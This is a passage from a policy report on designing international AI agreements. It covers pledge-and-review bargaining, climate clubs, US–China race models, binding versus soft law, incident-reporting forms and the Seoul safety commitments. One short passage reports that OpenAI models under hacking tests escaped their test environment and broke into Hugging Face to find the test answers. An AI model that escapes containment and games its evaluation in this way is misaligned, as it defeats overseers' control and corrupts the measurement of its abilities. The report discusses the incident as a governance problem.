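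Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, uses this to explain the move from Kyoto to Paris. By the 2010s several developing countries had become large economies, so bringing in more states was worth some loss of ambition. The explanation is plausible, but Harstad built the model to fit those two treaties. Eichner and Schopf (2021), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, compared the same two designs and found that in many cases countries do better under Kyoto's design, even though fewer countries join.

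For AI, the case for pledges looks weaker still. Their advantage comes from bringing in more states, and it disappears if only two states matter. In Harstad's model, two states contribute 1 unit each under a negotiated treaty and a quarter of a unit each under pledge and review. Pledges may be all that Washington and Beijing will sign, but a drafter who accepts them for that reason should expect each state to contribute less than it would under a negotiated treaty.

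### Making it worse to stay out

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposes keeping the demands on members high and penalising outsiders. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff, perhaps 2%, on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus estimates that the United States would lose about $10 billion a year if it were the only country outside the club. A small tariff would bring in most countries if the carbon price is at most about $50 a ton.

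Most sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, so it may not follow through on a threat to use them. A modest tariff can benefit the importing country at the outsider's expense, which makes the threat more credible. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) estimate that a climate club that threatens outsiders with tariffs could achieve 33 to 68% of what ideal worldwide carbon pricing would. Taxing the carbon in imports, without using the tax to pressure countries to join, would achieve only 3.4%.

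A club like this would break existing trade law, as Nordhaus admits, so governments would have to amend that law and prohibit retaliation. The lesson for other treaties is to look for penalties that members would be happy to impose. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans came close to meeting that standard.

### When the states are racing

In Barrett's model, when only two states are involved and both gain from joint restraint, they can always sustain it. This is somewhat encouraging for AI because the United States and China host nearly all the frontier developers. Finke takes the American lead to be about seven months.

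The model also relies on the assumption that restraint gets no harder as more states join. In a race it may get harder, because a state that carries on after everyone else has stopped is almost sure to win. The prize may also be much larger than in climate policy. A country that burns coal for an extra year gains a year of cheap power, but if AI can speed up AI research, a lead of a few months might grow into lasting military dominance. Nobody knows whether it would, but believing so is enough to give a government a reason to keep going.

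*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose to race or pause. The choice depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about the technology. Some invented scores give a feel for how these interact. Say that winning is worth 100, losing 0 and a catastrophe −100, and that an agreement removes the risk of catastrophe and is worth 50 to each side. The leader expects to win 70% of races that don't end in catastrophe. If R is the risk of catastrophe in a race, racing is worth

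(1 − R) × 70 − R × 100 = 70 − 170R

to the leader, which prefers the agreement if R is above about 12%. A leader with a 90% chance of winning needs R to be above 21%. The follower, with a 30% chance against the first leader, prefers the agreement whatever the risk. If both governments thought a catastrophe ten times worse, at −1,000, the two thresholds for the leader would fall to about 2% and 4%.

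A leading state has reason to accept limits if it takes the danger seriously or doubts that it will stay ahead, but little reason if it expects to win soon and to control what it builds. Each government acts on its own estimate of the risk, R, so a follower that puts it at 30% can't make a leader that puts it at 2% accept limits.

The terms of the agreement can change which state needs persuading. Suppose the agreement freezes the existing gap, making the agreement worth 80 to the leader and 20 to the follower. The leader then accepts at any level of risk, while the follower accepts only if R is above about 8%. A halt to all new training would favour the leader in this way. A common cap well below the frontier would favour the follower, which could catch up in any new models the cap allows.

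After signing an agreement, both sides still have to resist defecting from it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that stability depends on how much a state improves its chance of winning the race by defecting first. The defector has to weigh this gain against the risk of catastrophe that returns when the race restarts.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the follower advances through its own research and ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, less remains to copy, so a paused leader stays ahead longer than its raw lead suggests. But if computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other side has less time to respond. In the paper's example, the agreement holds until month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides extends this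 to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on assumed inputs, so a treaty should not adopt them, but they do suggest that a pause that lets chips accumulate needs its first serious review well within two years.

### Tools for getting states in

**Minimum participation.** Many treaties take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them. In the example with ten states, if the rule requires all ten to join, each gains 6.5 if they all do and nothing otherwise, so all should join. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) tested such rules in economic experiments, where players voted on the threshold, and found them highly effective. Unlike players bound by a fixed rule, governments can decide to go ahead with fewer members than the rule requires. If nine states ratify and one holds out,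 the tenth knows that the others would still gain 5.5 each by going ahead. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their minimum, which suggests that the rule mainly helps states to coordinate.

An AI treaty should name the states that must ratify it before it takes effect, because thirty states could ratify without any frontier AI developer among them. This requirement gives each named state a veto and delays the treaty while companies keep training larger models. The most likely failure is that a named state uses its veto to extract concessions or never ratifies. If the others decide to start without it, Harstad's work suggests signing for a short period, so that they can renegotiate with the missing state instead of locking in a smaller group.

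A treaty can set **different duties** for different states, so that eager states promise more than reluctant ones, as rich countries did under the Montreal Protocol. In an AI treaty, the states with frontier developers would accept caps and inspectors, chip-making states would track sales, and the rest would register large data centres and refuse to host prohibited runs. States would have to bargain at length over who belongs in which group, and any settlement can be undone when some of them strike a better deal among themselves. Nordhaus gives the example of three countries that share a gain of 300 equally. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third can then tempt one of those two with a better offer. In practice, the most likely failure is that a developer moves to a country with light duties. Applying the same thresholds everywhere avoids much of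 this trouble, and a state with no large data centres would still have little to do.

**Shared benefits.** In discussing states that stay outside its proposed halt, the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests offering members access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members. Members would have to give up computing time and money, and giving more states access to a capable model also spreads its dangerous abilities.

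The offer is most likely to fail because states do not trust it to last. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) describes what happened in June 2026, after Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking and defensive skills. Ten days later, the American government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. It lifted the order on 1 July, but by then every government in Europe had seen how quickly access could disappear. A treaty could make such a cutoff less likely by placing the shared computers in several countries and under the control of an international body, but members would then find it harder to cut off a state that cheats.

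Safety expertise, such as testing methods and accident reports, is easier and safer to share, but it is a poor reward for joining because members would want outsiders to have it too.

**Restrictions on supply.** The MIRI team would deny non-members advanced chips and the machines that make them. It thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies joined, outsiders could hardly produce modern AI hardware, and their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. These restrictions would also hurt members, because their chipmakers would lose sales. The team also proposes banning AI services from non-members, which is closer to Nordhaus's tariff because it protects members' companies from cheaper rivals.

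Supply restrictions will probably fail first when outsiders buy smuggled chips, find algorithms that need fewer chips, or recruit researchers from member states. Under the team's proposal, members would forbid their citizens from helping banned projects anywhere.

**Security assurances.** A government that gives up a chance at powerful AI may want a promise that its rivals won't turn their existing models against it, or that an ally will defend it if they do. Defending it could draw the ally into a war. A state could also break its promise. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

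No third country could protect the United States and China from each other. Each may have to rely on keeping its chips so that it could resume AI development if the other broke the agreement. According to the paper on hardware-enabled guarantees, an agreement based on verification may look less stable because states could abandon it suddenly, but it is also less likely to fail catastrophically for one side alone. For rivals, that protection is probably worth the risk of sudden withdrawal.

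### States without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, but they share the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. A worse escape could hit hospitals or banks in any country.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that a country such as Sweden must either adopt foreign AI and depend on whoever controls it, or limit its use and fall behind economically and militarily. Access to foreign AI also doesn't solve the safety problem, because customers have no say in how companies train and test the models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized economies pool their chips, energy, researchers and data to build frontier models together. They concede that Europe has about a tenth of America's working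 AI compute, and that nobody has shown that the newest methods for training across many sites work at the largest scale.

The partnership would give its members something to bargain with, but it would also add a frontier developer that the treaty would have to restrain. Some mid-sized states already have bargaining power. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control parts of the chip supply, and no export ban can work without their cooperation. In return for enforcing a ban, they could ask for votes, places on inspection teams and prompt reports of accidents, which would do more for their safety than a subscription to someone else's model.

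### Starting without the largest powers

Some people think concerned states should stop waiting for the United States and China. Their favourite precedent is the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. It began in 2007, after talks under a UN weapons convention had stalled because any state could block them. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues explain in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that, unlike in those talks, states committed to a goal before negotiating and gave themselves two years. They also allowed votes, so no state had a veto, and let campaign groups take part.

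Governments adopted the treaty in May 2008, and it entered into force in August 2010, according to Lex International (2024). It now has 112 parties, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any of them since its adoption. The parties have destroyed more than a million stockpiled cluster munitions, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross.

But the United States, Russia and China never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Thailand and Myanmar, all outside the treaty, used them in the year to mid-2026. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted at least seven transfers to Ukraine that the United States announced between July 2023 and October 2024. In March 2025 Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, became the first member to leave. At least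 47 countries condemned the decision, but withdrawal required only six months' notice. A paper for the treaty's review conference also lists slower accessions among its problems (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026).

Tefera and colleagues recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons, where it may well work because each state that gives up such a weapon removes some of the harm, even if others keep theirs. But a cap on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave almost all the dangerous training runs untouched. The MIRI team points out that a single reckless project outside the coalition could undo everyone else's caution.

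A smaller coalition could still do much of the preparation a later treaty would need. It could train inspectors, test their methods on its own data centres and agree on how to register chips. The treaty could therefore take effect in two stages. Registration and inspection would start once, say, thirty states had ratified, and the caps would bind only when both the United States and China had joined. No early member would then have to give up a technology while its rivals kept building it, which is the position Lithuania decided it could not accept. The second stage might never come, which would leave the inspectors with very little work.

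## Choose between a binding treaty and softer instruments

States that start registering chips before the United States and China join will have to sign some kind of document, but it can be a different type from the one that later sets the caps. States have three separate choices to make, rather than the single choice people often picture between a strong, slow treaty and a quick, weak declaration.

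### Legal force, precision and delegation

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) distinguishes hard law from soft law by obligation, precision and delegation. *Obligation* is whether a text binds its parties under international law. *Precision* is how exactly it defines what they must do. *Delegation* is how much power they give to a body such as a court or an inspectorate to interpret and apply the rules. An agreement that is strong on all three is hard law, and it becomes softer if the parties weaken any of them.

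A binding treaty can be vague. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, but not China. Parties must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess its risks, and report to each other on what they have done. But the treaty excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to national security. For private companies, each party can either apply the treaty's duties or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty also exempts most research on systems not yet in use. It sets no limit on training, so a government could probably let its companies train whatever they liked and still comply.

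An agreement can set precise limits without being legally binding. In 2015 Iran promised six world powers that it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and let international inspectors check. The American government called these promises political commitments, not a treaty. In 1988 bank regulators agreed in Basel that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. More than 100 countries adopted the rule, although no treaty required them to.

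If Halvia declared that it would stay below 10^25 FLOP and invited inspectors to check, it would restrain itself more than if it ratified a treaty to "take appropriate measures" on large training runs.

Abbott and Snidal argue that hard law makes promises more believable, because a government faces worse consequences for breaking them. It also takes longer to negotiate and requires states to give up more sovereignty, which they guard most closely in security matters. Soft law suits states that are unsure how an agreement will affect them and want to learn before they commit. With AI, the temptation to cheat is a reason for hard law, but uncertainty about what to limit is a reason for soft law. The best choice may therefore vary by target.

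### Four forms compared

| Form | Speed | Depth | Survives a change of government? | American approval | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full treaty | Usually years | Potentially high | Partly; leaving takes notice | Two thirds of the Senate, or a law passed by Congress | Slow without an adjustment clause |
| Framework convention with protocols | Quicker start, but each protocol takes more time | Low at first | The convention may; states can skip protocols | Easier for the convention, harder for strict protocols | By new protocols or annexes |
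| Binding procedure, non-binding targets | Months to years | Depends on each state's pledge | The reporting may; the targets need not | Sometimes the president alone | Each state revises its own target |
| Political commitment | Days to months | Usually low | Only if the next government agrees | None | Immediate |

The entries for **speed** describe the usual case, but treaties can be much faster. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it in September, and it took effect in October. However, the same governments had failed for the previous five years to agree on a broader ban. States can also apply a treaty provisionally before they ratify it, as they did with the main world trade agreement for 47 years from 1948.

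Political commitments can also have more **depth** than expected. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made similar promises eight days later, and the two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. Both leaders wanted to get rid of these weapons, partly because the Soviet Union was falling apart and might lose control of them, whereas governments do not yet have a similar desire to give up frontier AI.

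Making an agreement legally binding helps it **survive a change of government** less than people hope. In 2018 a new American president left the non-binding Iran nuclear deal, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. The next year he also left a binding treaty on medium-range missiles that the Senate had approved by 93 votes to 5 in 1988. The treaty required six months' notice and a statement of reasons, and the United States gave both, accusing Russia of cheating. A notice period gives the other parties time to respond, but it would not protect them from a government that used those months to prepare a large training run.

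**Domestic approval** is hardest in the United States, where 34 senators can block a treaty if all 100 vote. In 2012 the Senate rejected a convention on the rights of disabled people, modelled partly on American law, because the 61 to 38 vote in favour fell short of two-thirds. The Montreal Protocol passed by 83 to 0 and its Kigali Amendment by 69 to 27, with much of the chemical industry in favour. Some AI companies might support a treaty too. In June 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog, according to Gizmodo.

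American presidents have other ways to accept binding obligations. Congress can approve an agreement by majority vote in both houses, as it did in 1972 for the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers. A president can also make some agreements alone. A 1971 agreement of this kind, which took effect the day it was signed, requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An agreement to report AI incidents could take the same form, though a president would probably need Congress's approval to let foreign inspectors into private data centres.

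**Ease of revision** depends more on how an agreement is drafted than on whether it is binding. Under the main convention on safety at sea, many technical changes take effect automatically unless enough states object by a set date. A compute cap in a treaty annex could be revised the same way. Changing a cap in the main text might require a new Senate vote each time, and if efficiency triples each year, the cap would become much looser before the Senate could act.

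### Start with a framework?

José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), consider a framework convention on AI. States would first agree on aims, institutions and general duties, then add specific limits in protocols. Villalobos and Maas compare this with a separate treaty for each problem, which can leave gaps and give states no standing process for handling new ones. A framework can bring in states that are not ready to accept a cap, and it gives them regular meetings where they can negotiate one.

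One objection to starting with a framework convention and adding protocols later is that it is slow, and the danger could arrive while states are still negotiating basic arrangements such as the secretariat's location. The ozone framework led to the Montreal Protocol in two years, but the 1992 climate framework took five years to produce the Kyoto Protocol, which took another eight to enter into force. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention was adopted in 2003, but its first protocol was not adopted until 2012 and took effect in 2018. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a fixed compute cap would allow 243 times as much effective compute after five years.

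Villalobos and Maas accept that a framework convention is imperfect and propose a hybrid. It would have a wide scope and, from the start, specific duties on matters where states already agree, with protocols to cover the rest. This is much better than a convention that only sets out aims, but it works only if states already agree on something useful. The vague duties in the Council of Europe's treaty, also called a framework convention, suggest that states can agree on human rights language without agreeing on useful duties.

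A framework can also go wrong if governments treat the convention as proof that they have dealt with the problem. Drafters can reduce this risk by putting a deadline for the first protocol in the convention. They could also let willing states adopt a protocol without waiting for everyone else, though the convention would still be slow to bind reluctant states.

### What governments have agreed on AI

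The G20, a group of the largest economies that includes the United States and China, agreed on its Carolina Principles on 2 September 2026. The principles recommend that governments invest in basic research, help turn discoveries into products, and encourage the adoption of trusted technology. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), they also recommend relying on existing sector rules and adding new ones only for novel considerations. The ministers also issued a longer statement, and none of its six headings, as listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), mentions safety.

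White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told ministers that adopting the principles did not mean harmonising their laws or standardising their regulators (Gökkoyun, 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*). The principles have the widest backing of any recent AI text and involve the least restraint.

Finland and Norway asked for more, but the two leading powers did not join them. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission call for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, and the sharing of serious incident reports between governments. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The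 number of countries had reached 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Such an institution could run a target-and-review regime. But the leaders did not name thresholds, set a deadline, or promise to create it, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

Some of the same countries went a little further in Paris on 9 November. Nine states and nine companies, including France, Britain, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They promised a common framework for testing frontier models and said they would publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. The developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training. The wording on independent evaluation is weaker, since developers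 need to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The declaration also shows how easily a political text can change. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) is an early version with six states and ten companies, and lists incident reporting and risk management among the urgent priorities. The Dutch version, published a day later, has three more states, omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, and adds "verification" to that list. Adding the word to a treaty would have required an amendment, but signatories to a political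 text can probably drop verification as quickly as they accepted it.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact has no signatories yet. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails for it: human intervention, incident reporting, independent checks, and the principle that AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Those standards could supply the precision the guardrails lack. The G20 works by consensus, so any member can keep the standards out of a G20 agreement.

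### What Washington and Beijing will accept

After their September summit, the American and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details and reported plans for an AI dialogue in November. The public statements don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. If a model escaped from an American company, the Chinese government could not tell from the announcement whether or when it would be notified.

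The White House also said the presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Treaty drafters use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability. Under the presidents' usage, a ban on super intelligence would appear to cover all AI, including simple systems such as spam filters.

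The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes an interview in which he first applied this to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might break the broader version but comply with the narrower one. Negotiators would have to choose between them in a binding text, which may be one reason why both governments prefer an understanding.

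The two governments remain far apart on broader rules. In Shenzhen, Trump argued that rules could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted people to stay in charge of AI, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington had already planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Bessent argued that America's technological lead is its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On that view, a treaty that narrows the lead makes the United States less safe, so some officials who accept that AI is dangerous could still oppose a treaty.

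China's government is more supportive of global rules in its public statements, but it wants different ones. At the September G20 meeting, the Chinese vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, supported the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards and called openness inherent to AI development, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). A treaty that stopped companies publishing the weights of powerful models would conflict with that position on openness. China's support for global governance therefore doesn't show that it would accept inspections or a cap.

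Given these positions, some analysts would start small. Graham Webster and Ryan Hass, in *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* (Brookings Institution, 2024), advised the two governments to focus on what they could realistically achieve, including on military uses of AI. Technical exchange fits this approach well because engineers could compare ways of testing whether a model deceives its evaluators, or agree on categories of incident, without either country giving up any computer chips. If leaders later wanted a treaty, they would already have some shared definitions.

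The record so far offers modest support. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Six months later, their presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was useful, but it did not commit either country to slowing AI development. Technical exchange can also spread useful methods to a rival, so the governments would have to choose the subjects carefully.

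### Can voluntary promises hold?

According to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026), leading AI and technology firms signed a "morally binding" accord to "self-police" their work after a White House meeting at the end of September. Rival companies and foreign governments cannot enforce a moral obligation.

On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation launched the Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish estate where King Charles hosted AI executives in September. The ten principles grew out of confidential discussions, as the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) explains. They call for AI that serves people and the environment, for fairly shared benefits, and for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. The foundation did not intend them to prescribe a regulatory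 system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

It is unclear who has accepted them. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that named Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. But Faisal (2026) reports in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the text has no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism.

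Defenders of such accords can argue that the accords change what companies consider normal, and that a regulator can later turn a common practice into law. This argument is more convincing when the promises are specific. If a company publicly promises outside testing before every release and then skips it, journalists can expose the breach, and consumer protection authorities may be able to treat the promise as deceptive. A breach of a vague promise, such as one to serve humanity, would be hard to prove in any forum.

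Critics think competition will undermine even precise promises, since companies face the same free-rider problem as governments. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If governments believed that, both a treaty and a voluntary halt would be easier to achieve. The case for binding law is strongest when each government would stop if it were sure the others had stopped too.

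Nuclear testing offers evidence for both binding treaties and softer instruments. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The voluntary halt lasted almost three years, longer than most AI companies keep the same flagship model. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, for which it had plainly prepared during the halt. It carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest human-made explosion ever.

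The other governments learned of the new tests at once, and the United States resumed its own within weeks. A secret training run might stay hidden for months, and whoever ran it might gain more from a head start than a government resuming tests would. A voluntary cap on training is therefore likely to be less stable than the test moratorium was. A treaty wouldn't fix this by itself, since signing one doesn't reveal hidden data centres. It would help mainly by giving inspectors legal access and by making members pass laws that bind their companies. This is consistent with Hoffman and colleagues' finding that enforcement was the only design feature to show promise outside trade and finance.

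### Match the form to the target

A drafter can choose a form for each target by answering five questions in order:

1. Would a state that keeps the promise be badly hurt if a rival broke it? If not, a political commitment may be enough.
2. Could two competent inspectors agree on whether a state had complied? If not, the parties should make the reporting and meetings binding and leave the target as an aim.
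3. Does checking require entry to private sites or access to company records? If so, members need national laws, and a treaty should require them to pass those laws.
4. Will the number become outdated before governments can ratify a new one? If so, it belongs in an annex that the parties can adjust.
5. Can the necessary states approve the text at home? If not, they can begin with the parts that their leaders may accept alone.

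| Target | Suitable form | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious incidents | Political commitment now, then a short binding agreement | Cheap to keep; parties must first define an incident |
| Testing, audits and shutdown plans | Framework convention backed by national laws | The duties last, but the best methods change |
| Capability thresholds | Binding duty to report and meet, with the tests in an annex | Parties can agree to meet before they agree on a response |
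| Compute caps, chip limits and compulsory waits | Full treaty with adjustable numbers | A state that complies alone may lose the race |
| Maximum probability of catastrophe | Non-binding aim | Nobody can measure a breach |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Political commitment | Legal force adds little if nobody can inspect the system |

Incident reporting is the best candidate for an early binding duty. The Finnish-Norwegian Call, the Paris Declaration and the Manchester proposal all include it, and the United States and China have agreed on a channel for it. A framework convention like the one Villalobos and Maas propose could make it a specific duty from the start. Compute caps are the weakest candidate, because none of these texts contains one. A nonbinding cap would mainly restrain the states that least need restraining.

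A soft agreement should state the conditions for replacing it with binding law. One good condition is that signatories have filed comparable reports for two rounds and their testers now reach similar results, because a treaty could then set definite requirements. Another is evidence that companies are weakening their safeguards because competitors have already done so. That would show that voluntary restraint had begun to fail, and waiting for more reports would probably make the problem worse.

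The signatories could also agree now that certain events will start treaty talks within 30 days. These might include a model crossing a named capability threshold, or escaping its developer's control and causing serious damage. Such a clause can't force agreement, but the negotiators would arrive with a draft, common definitions and some knowledge of where they disagree, as the test-ban negotiators did in 1963 after five years of failed talks.

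## Collect reports and hold regular reviews

Reviewers can use reports from different countries only if they can compare them. Companies and governments already publish a great deal about AI safety, but mostly as prose, and nobody can tell whether one company's "robust safeguards" are stronger than another's. A regime therefore needs a standard reporting form and people to review the completed forms.

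### What a state should report

Halvia's government would sign its national report, but companies would supply almost all the facts, as national law would require. A usable form could have six parts:

| Part | Who supplies it | How often | Unit | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Chip sellers and owners | Every quarter | Number of each chip model; total FLOP/s in a stated number format | Who owns which chips |
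| Data centres | Operators | Every quarter, and before a new site opens | Megawatts and chips per site | Floor plans and security arrangements |
| Training runs | Developers | Before a run above the threshold starts, and when it ends | Total FLOP, counted by the treaty's rules | Methods and training data |
| Evaluation results | Developers and outside testers | Before each release or internal use | Score, test version, number of attempts, computing allowed per answer | Dangerous questions and answers |
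| Safeguards | Developers | Once a year, and after any change | Each required measure in place or not, with the date and result of its last test | Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet |
| Serious incidents | Developers, cloud companies and the public | Within hours or days | Number in each class of severity | Victims' names; technical details until someone fixes the flaw |

The evaluation results need such a detailed unit because a low score for a model like o1 may only mean that the tester allowed little computation per answer.

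The form should also make states do two sums. One covers chips:

chips at the start + chips acquired − chips retired or exported = chips at the end

If the form had required Halvia to enter the chipmakers' sales figure, the sum would have revealed the 4,000 missing chips on the day the report arrived.

The other sum accounts for how the chips were used. Halvia's largest training run used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so its three runs together used at most 1.8 × 10^25, or about 7% of what its declared site could do in a year. A report that listed only training runs would leave at least 93% of the site's annual capacity unexplained. Operators should therefore report how that capacity was divided among training, other research, serving customers and idle time. They could still lie, but inspectors could test the figures.

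Confidentiality works best when different audiences see different levels of detail. The public could see national totals and whether each model passed a threshold. Other governments could also see the size of each run and the location of each site, while only the inspectors would see who owns which chips. A government that withholds an entry should mark it as withheld so that readers don't mistake a missing figure for a zero.

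California already collects some of this. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with at least 10^26 FLOP and earn more than $500 million a year, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. When these companies release a model, the California Legislature requires them to publish a summary of their risk assessments and to disclose whether outsiders took part and whether the model reached any risk threshold. But the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and companies may redact what they call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). Two companies could therefore both obey the law and publish reports that can't be compared.

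### Passing incident reports to other countries

Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

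An international system could use all three deadlines. If lives were at risk, a developer would warn its government within 24 hours, and that government would warn any other country in danger. Otherwise, the developer would send a short notice within 72 hours, naming the model and stating whether the problem was contained and who else was running the model. A full report on causes and repairs would be due by day 15. If governments took one day to pass each notice on, other countries would hear by day 4, whereas they might not hear until day 16 under California's ordinary deadline alone.

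Neither state can create this system alone, since their laws send reports to their own officials. The California Legislature also exempted incident reports from public-records law and told officials to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing them. Under State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027. A hospital abroad would learn from the summary that a model had been involved in an incident, but not that it was running the same model. A treaty would have to authorise governments to share the model's name with each other.

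The parties would also need to define an incident more broadly than California's law does. That law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, although some deception by a model counts without an injury. The July escape in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face might therefore not qualify, even though other countries would want to hear about such a near miss.

Reviewers should interpret incident totals carefully. A country may report many incidents because its companies are honest, while a country with three frontier developers and no reported incidents in a year probably has a reporting problem. Companies also need to know what happens after they report, because a company that fears punishment for every notice will send fewer of them. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the consequences of reporting unclear in California.

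### The Seoul promises

AI companies already have a record of making safety promises and reporting on themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised the British and South Korean governments to assess their models for severe risks, set thresholds at which those risks became intolerable, and publish a framework for responding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep the risk below its threshold. Four more companies signed later.

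The sixteen companies had until February 2025 to meet their commitments. The Midas Project, an American watchdog, tracked their compliance and found that six had met the commitments fully, four had met them partly and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Midas Project (2025) gave no company a grade above B-.

Some signatories published late, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that tests AI models. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had written about AI that runs on devices, and six had published nothing, including France's Mistral and all three Chinese signatories. Using evidence up to June 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that one of the Chinese signatories,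 Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no framework, and still urged Mistral to publish a full one.

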